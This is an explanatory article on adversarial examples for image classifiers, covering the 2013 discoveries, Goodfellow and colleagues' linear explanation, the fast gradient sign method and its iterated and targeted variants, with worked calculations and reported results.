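# Adversarial examples in neural networks: the fast gradient sign method, the linear explanation and what came after

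## Small perturbations that change a classifier's answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, though a person would still label it correctly. In the familiar cases, the input is a photograph. A neural network that classifies a photograph correctly may call it an ostrich after an attacker shifts the pixel values by amounts too small to notice. Two groups published such attacks on neural networks in 2013. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they respond almost linearly to inputs with many dimensions. Researchers have been testing and disputing that argument ever since.

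### What the network computes

An image classifier takes a list of numbers x, one per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It computes a score for each possible class through layers of simple arithmetic, using weights θ that are set during training. Its answer is the class with the highest score. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

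The loss, J(θ, x, y), measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an image x with true label y. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label, so it is near zero for a confident correct answer and grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero. Each training step computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

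Backpropagation computes these derivatives by applying the chain rule backwards from the loss, one layer at a time. At the first layer, this gives the derivative of the loss with respect to that layer's outputs, and multiplying by the layer's weights gives the derivative with respect to the pixels. Training doesn't need this last derivative because it changes only the weights, but an attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the pixels. The input gradient ∇ₓJ lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value increased, and computing it takes about as much computation as one training step on one image.

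Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and replaces every negative result with zero, which gives max(0, Wx + b). For a given image, each unit is either on, passing its value through, or off, outputting zero. Unless the image sits exactly at a switching point, a small enough change leaves every unit in its current state, and the network then computes a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. The class scores are therefore piecewise linear in the pixels, made of connected pieces that each have a constant slope. A one-pixel example is max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5), which rises with slope 1 from x = 0 to x = 0.5 and then falls with slope −1. With enough units, the pieces can be tiny and the whole function can bend sharply, so piecewise linearity alone doesn't establish how linear a trained network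 is over the distance an attacker moves the image, and this has to be measured.

Most of the experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, each with 28 × 28 grey pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs in ten classes, each with 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs of objects and animals. Its standard version has 1,000 classes, and networks usually take a crop of 224 × 224 colour pixels, or 150,528 numbers.

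### How small is small

Write f_k(x) for the score of class k and δ for the perturbation. In the definition that *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) gives for image classifiers, an attack succeeds if it finds a δ with

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta)\neq y,\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon,\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n .$$

The last condition only keeps the result a valid image. The more important middle condition limits the attacker's change, measured by the norm ‖·‖ₚ, to at most ε, the perturbation budget. The budget stands in for the requirement that a person would still give the right label. This works only while ε is small.

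Three norms are commonly used to measure the size of a perturbation. Suppose an image has three pixels and the attacker adds (0.02, −0.02, 0.01). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, 0.02. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.0004 + 0.0004 + 0.0001) = 0.03. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, 0.05. If the attacker instead changes only one pixel, adding (0.05, 0, 0), all three norms equal 0.05. Both perturbations fit within an ℓ1 budget of 0.05, but only the first fits within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, describes the effect of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on real images as a faint blur over all pixels and that of ℓ1 attacks as a sprinkle of salt-and-pepper noise.

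The norms also scale differently with image size. A change of ε in every one of n pixel values has an ℓ∞ norm of ε, an ℓ2 norm of ε√n and an ℓ1 norm of εn. The most common budget, according to *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024), is 8/255 in ℓ∞, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary digital image. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022) pairs it with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The two budgets are not equivalent, since a perturbation that changes every entry of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Neither norm tracks human vision very well. Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that a change of ε to one corner pixel has the same ℓ∞ norm as a change of ε to the entire picture.

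Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Testing every perturbation is impossible, and a stronger attack might succeed where another failed, so accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) therefore ran a standard ensemble of attacks on each model in *RobustBench*, their public ranking of defended models, and invited outsiders to submit stronger attacks. Robust accuracy also depends on ε, the limit on perturbation size. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against increasing ε, because a model that is more accurate than another on clean images can be much less accurate once small perturbations are allowed.

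Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, and so can compute input gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, either the label or the class probabilities. In an intermediate case, an attacker who knows roughly what sort of model is in use can train a surrogate on similar data, attack the surrogate, and hope that the same inputs fool the target. Researchers mostly evaluate defences in the white-box setting because, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains, it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence.

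### Two discoveries in 2013

People who worked on spam filters had known for years that linear classifiers were easy to fool. Biggio and Roli trace the first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a spammer could get past a linear filter by changing a few words, starting with those with the largest weights. Many hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files had worked on only 0.025% of the files, and they wrongly credited the nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli argue that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too crude for this one.

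Both men also co-wrote *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013), which overturned the result by using the gradient to deal with the nonlinearity. The classifiers compute a number g(x), positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones, and the attack takes small steps down the gradient of g. Whenever a step goes beyond a set distance from the original file, the attack moves the point back to the edge of the permitted range. It stops when further steps no longer lower g appreciably. The attack aims for a confident mistake because a defender can shift the threshold to catch a file that barely crosses the boundary.

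The first test of the method used MNIST digits. It made a linear classifier take a 3 for a 7, although the altered image only weakly resembled a 7. A test on detecting malicious PDF files was closer to practice. The classifier's features were keyword counts, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. With the detector set to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of clean files, adding five to ten keywords got malicious files past a linear classifier almost every time. An attacker without access to the detector, who trained a surrogate on just 100 files, did only slightly worse.

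Small neural networks seemed much tougher, and the reason is instructive. For a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units (smooth S-shaped functions that level off at 0 and 1), the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}=g(1-g)\sum_k w_k\,h_k(1-h_k)\,v_{ki},$$

where h_k is the output of hidden unit k, v_ki connects input i to that unit, and w_k connects the unit to the output. (In this formula g runs from 0 to 1.) When the network is very sure of its answer, g(1 − g) is close to zero and the whole gradient nearly vanishes, so descent stalls before it starts. Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate files, and the networks then let through far more. Their apparent robustness had come largely from a flat gradient.

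In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. By Biggio and Roli's account, they wanted to see what deep networks had learned, and they expected visible changes to the object or its background. The changes they found were almost imperceptible.

Their attack fixes the outcome and minimises the size of the change, where Biggio and colleagues had fixed the size and sought the most damaging outcome. For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, they looked for the shortest perturbation r, in ℓ2 norm, such that the network assigns x + r to l and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard. They instead minimised

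$$c\,\|r\| + J(\theta,\,x+r,\,l),$$

which trades the size of the change against the loss on the wrong label. A large c keeps r small but may leave the label as it was, and a small c changes the label at the cost of a larger r, so they searched over c as well. The optimiser was L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates the curvature of a function from its recent gradients. Every image needed its own optimisation, with many gradient computations for each value of c. That made the attack slow, and Goodfellow and colleagues later named the expense as the obstacle to training networks on such examples.

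The attack worked on every sample they tried. For 64 images given to AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet network, the average distortion was 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two steps out of 255. The MNIST results are more informative because they include purely linear models. Distortion here is the root-mean-square change per pixel, and "weight decay" is a penalty on large weights:

| Model (MNIST) | Error on unaltered training images | Error with random noise of size 0.1 | Average distortion that brings error to 100% |
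|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.062 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 10% | 10.1% | 0.10 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 21.2% | 18.3% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 0% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 0% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder features, 400 units | 0.57% | 0.8% | 0.086 |

Random noise of size 0.1 had essentially no effect on the accuracy of any of these models, but a chosen perturbation of about 0.06 could make either of the two-hidden-layer networks misclassify every image. With random noise of size 1, the digits were hardly readable to a person, yet a network still classified about half of them correctly. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size, and random noise is almost never in a direction that causes errors.

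Szegedy and colleagues also computed an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a small change in its input. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product over the eight layers with weights, ignoring the normalisation steps, is nearly 800,000. A small product would have ruled out adversarial examples but, as the researchers noted, a large one does not prove that they exist.

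### Pockets

The results looked contradictory because a network that labels new images correctly has presumably learned something general, yet it mislabels an image almost identical to each of them. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of such low probability that a test set almost never contains one, even though there is one near virtually every image. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which can be found arbitrarily close to any real number even though a real number picked at random has probability zero of being rational.

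Tanay and Griffin later turned the comparison into a classifier that labels every irrational number correctly as positive or negative and every rational number incorrectly. Its probability of error on a randomly drawn real number is zero, yet every number it gets right has errors arbitrarily close by. This shows how a classifier can have perfect test accuracy and still have adversarial examples near every input, but it doesn't explain why training would produce such a classifier. Tanay and Griffin found no mechanism in the 2013 paper beyond a suggestion that deep networks are highly nonlinear, and Szegedy and colleagues conceded in that paper that they had no deep understanding of how often such inputs occur.

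These networks' scores vary continuously with the pixels, so if a wrong class beats the right one at some point, it also does so throughout a small ball around that point. The errors therefore fill regions with volume, which the rationals do not, so the comparison can't be right if taken literally. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) cites later experiments in which adversarial examples formed whole regions of the input space rather than isolated points. The other half of the guess, that adversarial examples have low probability, doesn't hold in general either. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a demonstration that they can also lie where the data are dense.

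The continuity argument does not rule out a looser version of the pocket explanation, in which the pockets are small but solid. That version still doesn't explain why the same perturbation often fools a second network trained separately, which Szegedy and colleagues had also observed. It also doesn't explain the results for linear classifiers in the top rows of their table. In a linear classifier, each class occupies a single convex region with flat sides, which leaves no room for pockets, yet the least regularised linear model failed on every image at a distortion of 0.062, almost the same as for the deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues started from the linear models.

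## The linear explanation

Digital images usually discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should give the same answer for x and x + η if every entry of η is smaller than that. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a linear classifier with enough inputs will still give different answers.

### Adding up small changes

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products to get a score w·x, and chooses the class by the sign of the score. (A constant added to the score makes no difference to the argument.) After the attacker adds η, the score is

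$$w\cdot(x+\eta)=w\cdot x+w\cdot\eta .$$

The attacker wants w·η to be as large as possible while every entry of η stays between −ε and ε. Each pixel contributes its own term wᵢηᵢ, which can be at most ε|wᵢ|. The attacker reaches that maximum by raising the pixel by ε if its weight is positive and lowering it by ε if its weight is negative. The best choice is therefore η = ε sign(w), and it raises the score by

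$$w\cdot\eta=\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\varepsilon\|w\|_1=\varepsilon m n,$$

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. To lower the score by the same amount, the attacker reverses every sign. The ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation is ε however many pixels there are, but its effect grows in proportion to n, provided that m does not shrink as n grows (critics later disputed this).

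Suppose each image has 784 pixels, like an MNIST digit, every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05, and ε is 0.1. Changing one pixel by ε moves the score by only 0.005, but changing all 784 in the directions that lower the score reduces it by 3.92. If the original score was 2, the attack lowers it to −1.92. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts these scores to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.13.

If the attacker instead chooses the sign of each change at random, most of the contributions cancel. Their sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.005 × √784 = 0.14, so the score barely moves. The chosen perturbation has 28 times the effect of a typical random one with the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. This ratio is √n when all the weights have the same magnitude, or about 388 for an ImageNet crop. In general it is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is smaller than √n when a few large weights dominate. The calculation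 explains the gap between random noise and chosen perturbations in the linear rows of the 2013 table.

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the perturbation that exactly reverses a linear score. It changes every pixel by 2|w·x|/‖w‖₁, or about 0.10 in the example, and half that change brings the score to zero. The book calls high input dimension only "a potential cause" of adversarial examples. It adds that when the true labels also follow a linear rule, adversarial examples exist if the image is further from the true boundary than from the classifier's. A linear classifier that had learned the true rule exactly would have none, because any change that flipped its answer would also flip the correct label. The dot-product argument therefore explains why a linear score is so sensitive, but not why the learned weights differ from the correct ones.

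Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to "accidental steganography" (steganography is the practice of hiding a message, for example inside an ordinary picture). The model responds only to the part of the image that lines up with its weights, even when other parts are much stronger.

### Threes and sevens

They tested the argument on logistic regression, for which it is exact. The model computes the probability of one class as σ(w·x + b), where σ is the logistic function, and its loss on an image with label y = ±1 is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). The derivative of this loss with respect to the pixels is a positive number times −yw. The fast gradient sign method therefore adds a multiple of sign(−yw), which has the signs of the weights if y is −1 and the opposite signs if y is +1. No perturbation with the same ℓ∞ norm raises the loss more.

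The model classified MNIST 3s and 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, the error rate rose to 99%. The pattern they added is the signs of the weights, and to a person it doesn't look related to 3s or 7s.

A change of 0.25 is about 64 steps out of 255, which is plainly visible and far above the precision limit where the argument began. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" justifies this size on the grounds that MNIST pixels are almost all either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the altered digits easily. The test doesn't cover imperceptible changes, but it does show that a linear classifier can fail on nearly every image while a person still reads the digits correctly.

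### From linear models to deep ones

A deep network's score is not a dot product with the pixels, so extending the argument to deep networks takes a further hypothesis. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are linear enough, over the distance an attacker moves, for the same attack to work. Near a given image, the loss is approximately

$$J(\theta,x+\eta,y)\approx J(\theta,x,y)+\eta\cdot\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y),$$

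so the input gradient takes the place of the weights and the best perturbation is ε times its sign.

They expected this because of how people design networks. A sigmoid unit has a slope of at most 1/4. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so the early layers of a deep sigmoid network may receive almost no signal to learn from. A ReLU that is on has a slope of 1, which preserves the gradient. LSTM units, which are used in networks for sequences, also preserve it because they carry their memory forward mainly by addition. Even people who train sigmoid networks try to keep the units in the middle of their range, where the curve is nearly straight.

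Most of the 2014 experiments used maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions of their input. Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013) introduced these units in *Maxout Networks* to suit dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Under dropout, the proportion of ReLUs stuck at zero rose to 60%. No gradient passes through a ReLU in that state, but one always passes through a maxout unit. On a large set of house-number photographs, a small ReLU network stalled at a training error of 7.3%, while the same network with maxout units reached 5.1%. *Maxout Networks* also argued that dropout pushes maxout units to have large linear regions around the training images. If so, the networks in the 2014 tests were unusually linear, and a linear attack was more likely to work on them than on networks in general.

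Some evidence comes from less linear networks. In Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 table, networks with two hidden layers of sigmoid units were about as easy to fool as the least regularised linear model. This fits the hypothesis if those units were operating in the nearly linear part of their range, but the 2014 paper describes that as normal practice and doesn't measure it.

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a simple attack on deep networks as evidence that linearity was the cause. The success shows that the gradient at the original image points in a damaging direction, but the loss can curve considerably and still rise in that direction, so linearity has to be measured separately. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a step along the gradient finds adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights.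 This gives the linear explanation some theoretical support and shows that the attack can work on untrained networks. The same paper notes that a purely geometric account, in which most points of a high-dimensional space lie near any boundary that splits it, explains why adversarial examples are common but not why a single gradient finds them so easily.

By 2016 the linear explanation was the generally accepted one, according to Tanay and Griffin, who were arguing against it.

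### Tests of rival explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested other explanations for adversarial examples, using MNIST and ε = 0.25 throughout. One was that ordinary classifiers are vulnerable because they learn only to separate the classes, and that a generative model, which learns the distribution of the images themselves, would resist. They tested this on the multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine because it is a generative model that classifies digits directly, with an error rate of 0.88%, and has a gradient the attack can use. The attack raised the error rate to 97.5%. This shows that generative training is not enough by itself, but they acknowledged that another generative model might do better.

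Another idea was that adversarial examples exploit the quirks of individual networks, which would average out over many networks. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested this by training twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and combining them. Perturbations aimed at the whole ensemble gave an error rate of 91.1%, against 89.4% for a single maxout network under the same attack. Perturbations aimed at just one member still made the ensemble misclassify 87.9% of the digits, so the members must share most of their weaknesses. However, the twelve networks had the same design and training data, so the test provides little evidence about ensembles of different kinds of model.

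The remaining test used a model that the linear argument does not cover. A radial basis function (RBF) unit responds to the distance between the input and a centre μ. In the simplest form, its output is exp(−γ‖x − μ‖²), which is close to 1 near the centre and falls towards zero in every direction, whereas a linear score grows without limit in one direction. A shallow RBF network got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune" in the sense that they have low confidence when they are wrong.

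The RBF network still had an error rate of 55.4% under attack, so it wasn't immune in the usual sense. The paper doesn't give its error rate on clean digits, so we don't know how much the attack raised it. The confidence of 1.2% also isn't directly comparable with the figures for the other networks, because the RBF network gives each class a separate yes-or-no probability. A softmax over ten classes always gives its top class at least 10%. Finally, the attack was the one-step method derived for linear models. On a strongly curved function, it may miss adversarial examples that a longer search would find, as the first attack on nonlinear PDF detectors did.

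Stronger attacks have since given the claim better support. A kernel machine scores an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to each training image. With a Gaussian kernel, it is an RBF network with one unit centred on every training image. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked such models with an iterated gradient method that adapts its step size. They also used a gradient-free attack, in case flat gradients had caused the first attack to miss errors. As ε grew, kernel machines lost accuracy more slowly than normally trained neural networks. On tasks with more than two classes, the gap in some cases reached 40 percentage points, though both kinds of model had almost the same accuracy on clean images.

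The result depends on tuning. Yadav and colleagues needed properly chosen settings for their Gaussian models, and they cite an earlier study that found classifiers with Gaussian kernels not robust. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024) proves a lower bound on the perturbation needed to fool a Gaussian RBF classifier, but that bound could be small. The choice of model family clearly affects robustness. However, kernel machines differ from neural networks in more than their curvature, so the comparison does not show that linearity is the reason.

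### Confident answers to noise

If scores grow linearly, they should be most extreme far from the training data, even on meaningless inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues fed their models noise, drawing each pixel independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted an error whenever a model gave any class a probability above 50%.

| Model | Error rate on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
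|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax (MNIST) | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Maxout network with separate yes-or-no outputs (MNIST) | 68% | 87.9% |
| Linear softmax classifier (MNIST) | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network (MNIST) | 0% | none |
| Convolutional maxout network (CIFAR-10) | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The linear explanation predicts the RBF result, but the other rows are harder to interpret. Replacing the softmax with separate outputs cut the error of the same type of network by 30 percentage points, so part of the effect comes from forcing the probabilities to add up to one. The only purely linear model also did better than either maxout network, so the degree of linearity can't be the only factor. The steepness of the score also matters, and a deep network's score can be much steeper.

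Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, turned the observation into a theorem. Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, and each covers a convex region. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't come back to it, so αx eventually enters a region and stays there. From then on, the score of class k is

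$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,v_k\cdot x+a_k,$$

where v_k and a_k are fixed. The gap between the top class and every other class grows in proportion to α, and the softmax pushes the top probability towards 1. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes have the same slope vector within a region. In an RBF network, every score instead falls to zero far from the data, so each of K classes ends up with a probability close to 1/K.

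The theorem does not directly apply to images whose pixel values are confined to the range from 0 to 1. About half of the pixel values in the 2014 noise were negative and another sixth were above 1, so the noise did not consist of valid images. Hein and colleagues tried blurred noise that stayed within the range. Average confidence in the top class was 0.46 for an MNIST network and 0.83 for a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.99 and 0.95 on real test images. After an attacker adjusted the noise by up to 0.3 per pixel, both networks gave an average confidence of 1.000. Valid noise is therefore a smaller problem than the 2014 figures suggest, unless an attacker optimises it.

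Overconfidence on noise and adversarial examples near real images are partly separate problems. When Hein and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about noise, its confidence on noise fell to 0.100, the lowest possible with ten classes, but its confidence on adversarial versions of test images stayed at 1.000. Training it on adversarially adjusted noise lowered its confidence on those images to 0.633. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding an extra output class prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the data, including in ReLU networks. The noise tests therefore support the account of how linear scores behave far from the data more than the claim about small perturbations.

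### Easy to train, easy to fool

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded more broadly that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb". They didn't think depth was to blame. A linear classifier's output cannot stay constant around each training image and still differ between images, but the output of a network with a large enough hidden layer can. Ordinary training doesn't require this, and the units that would encourage it are hard to train. They tried several networks with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks, and every one with enough curvature to resist the attack had a high error on its training data. They hoped that better optimisation methods would eventually remove this conflict between easy training and resistance to perturbation.

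RBF layers had already fallen out of use by then. *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra, 2018) traces them to LeNet-5, an early digit-reading network whose last layer measured the distance to a reference pattern for each class. That layer needed several tricks, tuned to MNIST, to stop the gradient from vanishing, and researchers replaced it with a softmax that trained faster and was slightly more accurate. Habib Zadeh and colleagues proposed a different loss that they say avoids vanishing gradients, and they let the network reject inputs far from every class. The network was accurate and resisted several attacks, but they tested it only on MNIST.

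de Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, set out to answer the 2014 conjecture directly. His units resemble RBF units but respond only to the single pixel that differs most from the centre, after scaling, so small changes to many pixels can't add up within a unit. With true gradients, his largest network reached only 86% accuracy on MNIST. When he replaced the derivatives with artificial ones that fade more slowly away from the centre, it reached 97%, which suggests that the difficulty lay in the training method and could be overcome.

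His robustness figures are less convincing. The network kept 93% accuracy at ε = 0.3 under projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small gradient steps within the permitted range. But the same attack left an ordinary ReLU network with 67% accuracy, even though a single gradient-sign step had cut it to 2%. Since the attack missed so many known errors in the ReLU network, it can't establish that the first network has few.

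Kernel machines are a more serious counterexample to the supposed conflict between being easy to train and being nonlinear in the inputs. Their scores are nonlinear in the pixels but linear in the weights that training adjusts, and the simplest version can be trained by solving one system of linear equations. However, a standard kernel machine compares each new image with every training image, which becomes impractical for large datasets, and it learns no features of its own.

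## The fast gradient sign method and its iterated versions

For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the attack in one line:

$$x^{\text{adv}}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds the worst perturbation exactly for logistic regression, but for a deep network it solves an approximate version of the attacker's problem. Most of the methods derived from it were developed because that approximation is inaccurate over part of the distance the perturbation covers.

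### Why the sign

The attacker wants the perturbation η that makes J(θ, x + η, y) as large as possible while no entry of η exceeds ε in size. There is no formula for this η in a deep network, so the attacker uses a first-order approximation of the loss around the original image x. Only the term η·g then depends on η, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, evaluated at x. Maximising this term is the same problem as for the linear classifier, with g in place of the weights, so the best perturbation is ε sign(g) and the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁.

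The sign comes from the choice of norm. In general, the largest value of η·g over all perturbations of size at most 1 is the dual norm of g. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, state the rule for the whole family of norms: to first order, the best ℓp attack of size ε raises the loss by

$$\varepsilon\,\|g\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1 .$$

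When the perturbation η has an ℓ∞ limit of ε, as in FGSM, the largest possible η·g is ε‖g‖₁, where g is the gradient. Under an ℓ2 limit, the maximum is ε‖g‖₂. Because η·g equals ‖η‖₂‖g‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, the best step is parallel to the gradient, with η = εg/‖g‖₂. Under an ℓ1 limit, the best step changes only the pixel with the largest gradient entry in absolute value, by the full ε.

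For an image of three pixels with g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.05) and ε = 0.1, FGSM gives the step (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.005 = 0.075. The third pixel moves as far as the first, although it contributes a tenth as much, because the ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately and moving one doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

That step has a Euclidean length of 0.173. An ℓ2 step of the same length is (0.160, −0.064, 0.016), with a predicted rise of 0.094. This rise is larger than FGSM's because the step concentrates on the first pixel, but moving that pixel by 0.16 breaks the ℓ∞ limit of 0.1. Shrinking the whole step to meet the limit lowers the predicted rise to about 0.059, below FGSM's.

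### One step, start to finish

The procedure for one image is short:

1. Run the image through the network and compute the loss on its label. (An attacker who doesn't know the true label can use the network's own answer.)
2. Run backpropagation all the way to the pixels, with the weights held fixed, to get the input gradient.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry.
4. Multiply by ε and add the result to the image.
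5. Clip every pixel to the valid range, 0 to 1.

The 2014 formula leaves out the last step, clipping pixels to their valid range. This can matter on an MNIST digit, where most pixels are close to 0 or 1. If the perturbation would lower a pixel that is already 0, clipping removes that change. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, describe clipping as an option in their FGSM code. They also warn that a model may have high accuracy under attack only because the attack was implemented weakly, so they wanted researchers to share one implementation and report its settings.

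The best-known FGSM image is a photograph of a panda from ImageNet. With ε = 0.007, the attack changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, and a person sees no difference between the two pictures. An ε of 0.007 was one step on the 8-bit scale after GoogLeNet's rescaling of the pixels. One picture says nothing about how often the attack works, but Goodfellow and colleagues also gave error rates on whole test sets:

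| Model | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear softmax classifier (MNIST) | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network (MNIST) | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network (CIFAR-10) | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The linear model failed more often than the maxout network, but with less confidence. For CIFAR-10, an ε of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation, because the images were not on the 0-to-1 scale but had been preprocessed to give the pixel values a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Taking the sign of the gradient is not essential, since rotating the vector of pixel values by a small angle towards the gradient also reliably produced adversarial examples.

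A single step was less effective against ImageNet networks. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Google's Inception v3 using all 50,000 validation images. They measured ε on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. Even at ε = 2, FGSM halved accuracy. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to ε = 32 and approached zero only near ε = 128, where the noise also hides the object from people.

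A purely linear account does not easily explain that plateau. In a linear classifier, going further in the same direction keeps raising the loss, and a large enough step always causes an error. On Inception v3, raising the perturbation limit sixteenfold caused hardly any more images to be misclassified. For many images, the initial gradient direction must have stopped being useful well before the end of the step.

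### Choosing the wrong answer

FGSM pushes the image away from its correct class and leaves the new class to chance. With 1,000 ImageNet classes, the result may be dull, such as one breed of sled dog mistaken for another. A targeted attack picks the wrong answer in advance and lowers the loss on it, which only takes a change of label and a minus sign:

$$x^{\text{adv}}=x-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y_{\text{target}})\big).$$

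Kurakin and colleagues targeted the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the unaltered image. For a well-trained network, that class is usually very different from the correct one, so a successful attack might make the network classify a dog as an aeroplane.

### Many small steps

The basic iterative method, from the same paper, replaces the single jump with a series of small ones and computes a new gradient after each:

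$$x_{t+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x_t,y))\big\},\qquad x_0=x .$$

The clipping function keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of α = 1 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. Because the steps can add up to more than ε, a pixel can still reach the edge of its allowed range after a few moves in the wrong direction.

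A two-pixel example shows what the new gradients are worth. Suppose that changing the pixels by δ₁ and δ₂ changes the loss by

$$\delta_1+10\,\delta_2\,(0.03-\delta_1),$$

with ε = 0.1. At the original image the gradient is (1, 0.3), so FGSM raises both pixels by 0.1. The linear approximation predicts a rise of 0.13. The actual rise is 0.03, because once δ₁ passes 0.03, raising the second pixel lowers the loss.

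With steps of 0.02, the attack raises both pixels for two steps, reaching (0.04, 0.04). The gradient there is (0.6, −0.1), so the attack starts lowering the second pixel while still raising the first. After nine steps it reaches (0.1, −0.1), where the loss has risen by 0.17, the largest rise possible within the budget. An attack limited to five steps of 0.02 would stop at (0.1, −0.02) with a rise of 0.114, because its first two steps moved the second pixel in the wrong direction and it had too few steps left to reach −0.1.

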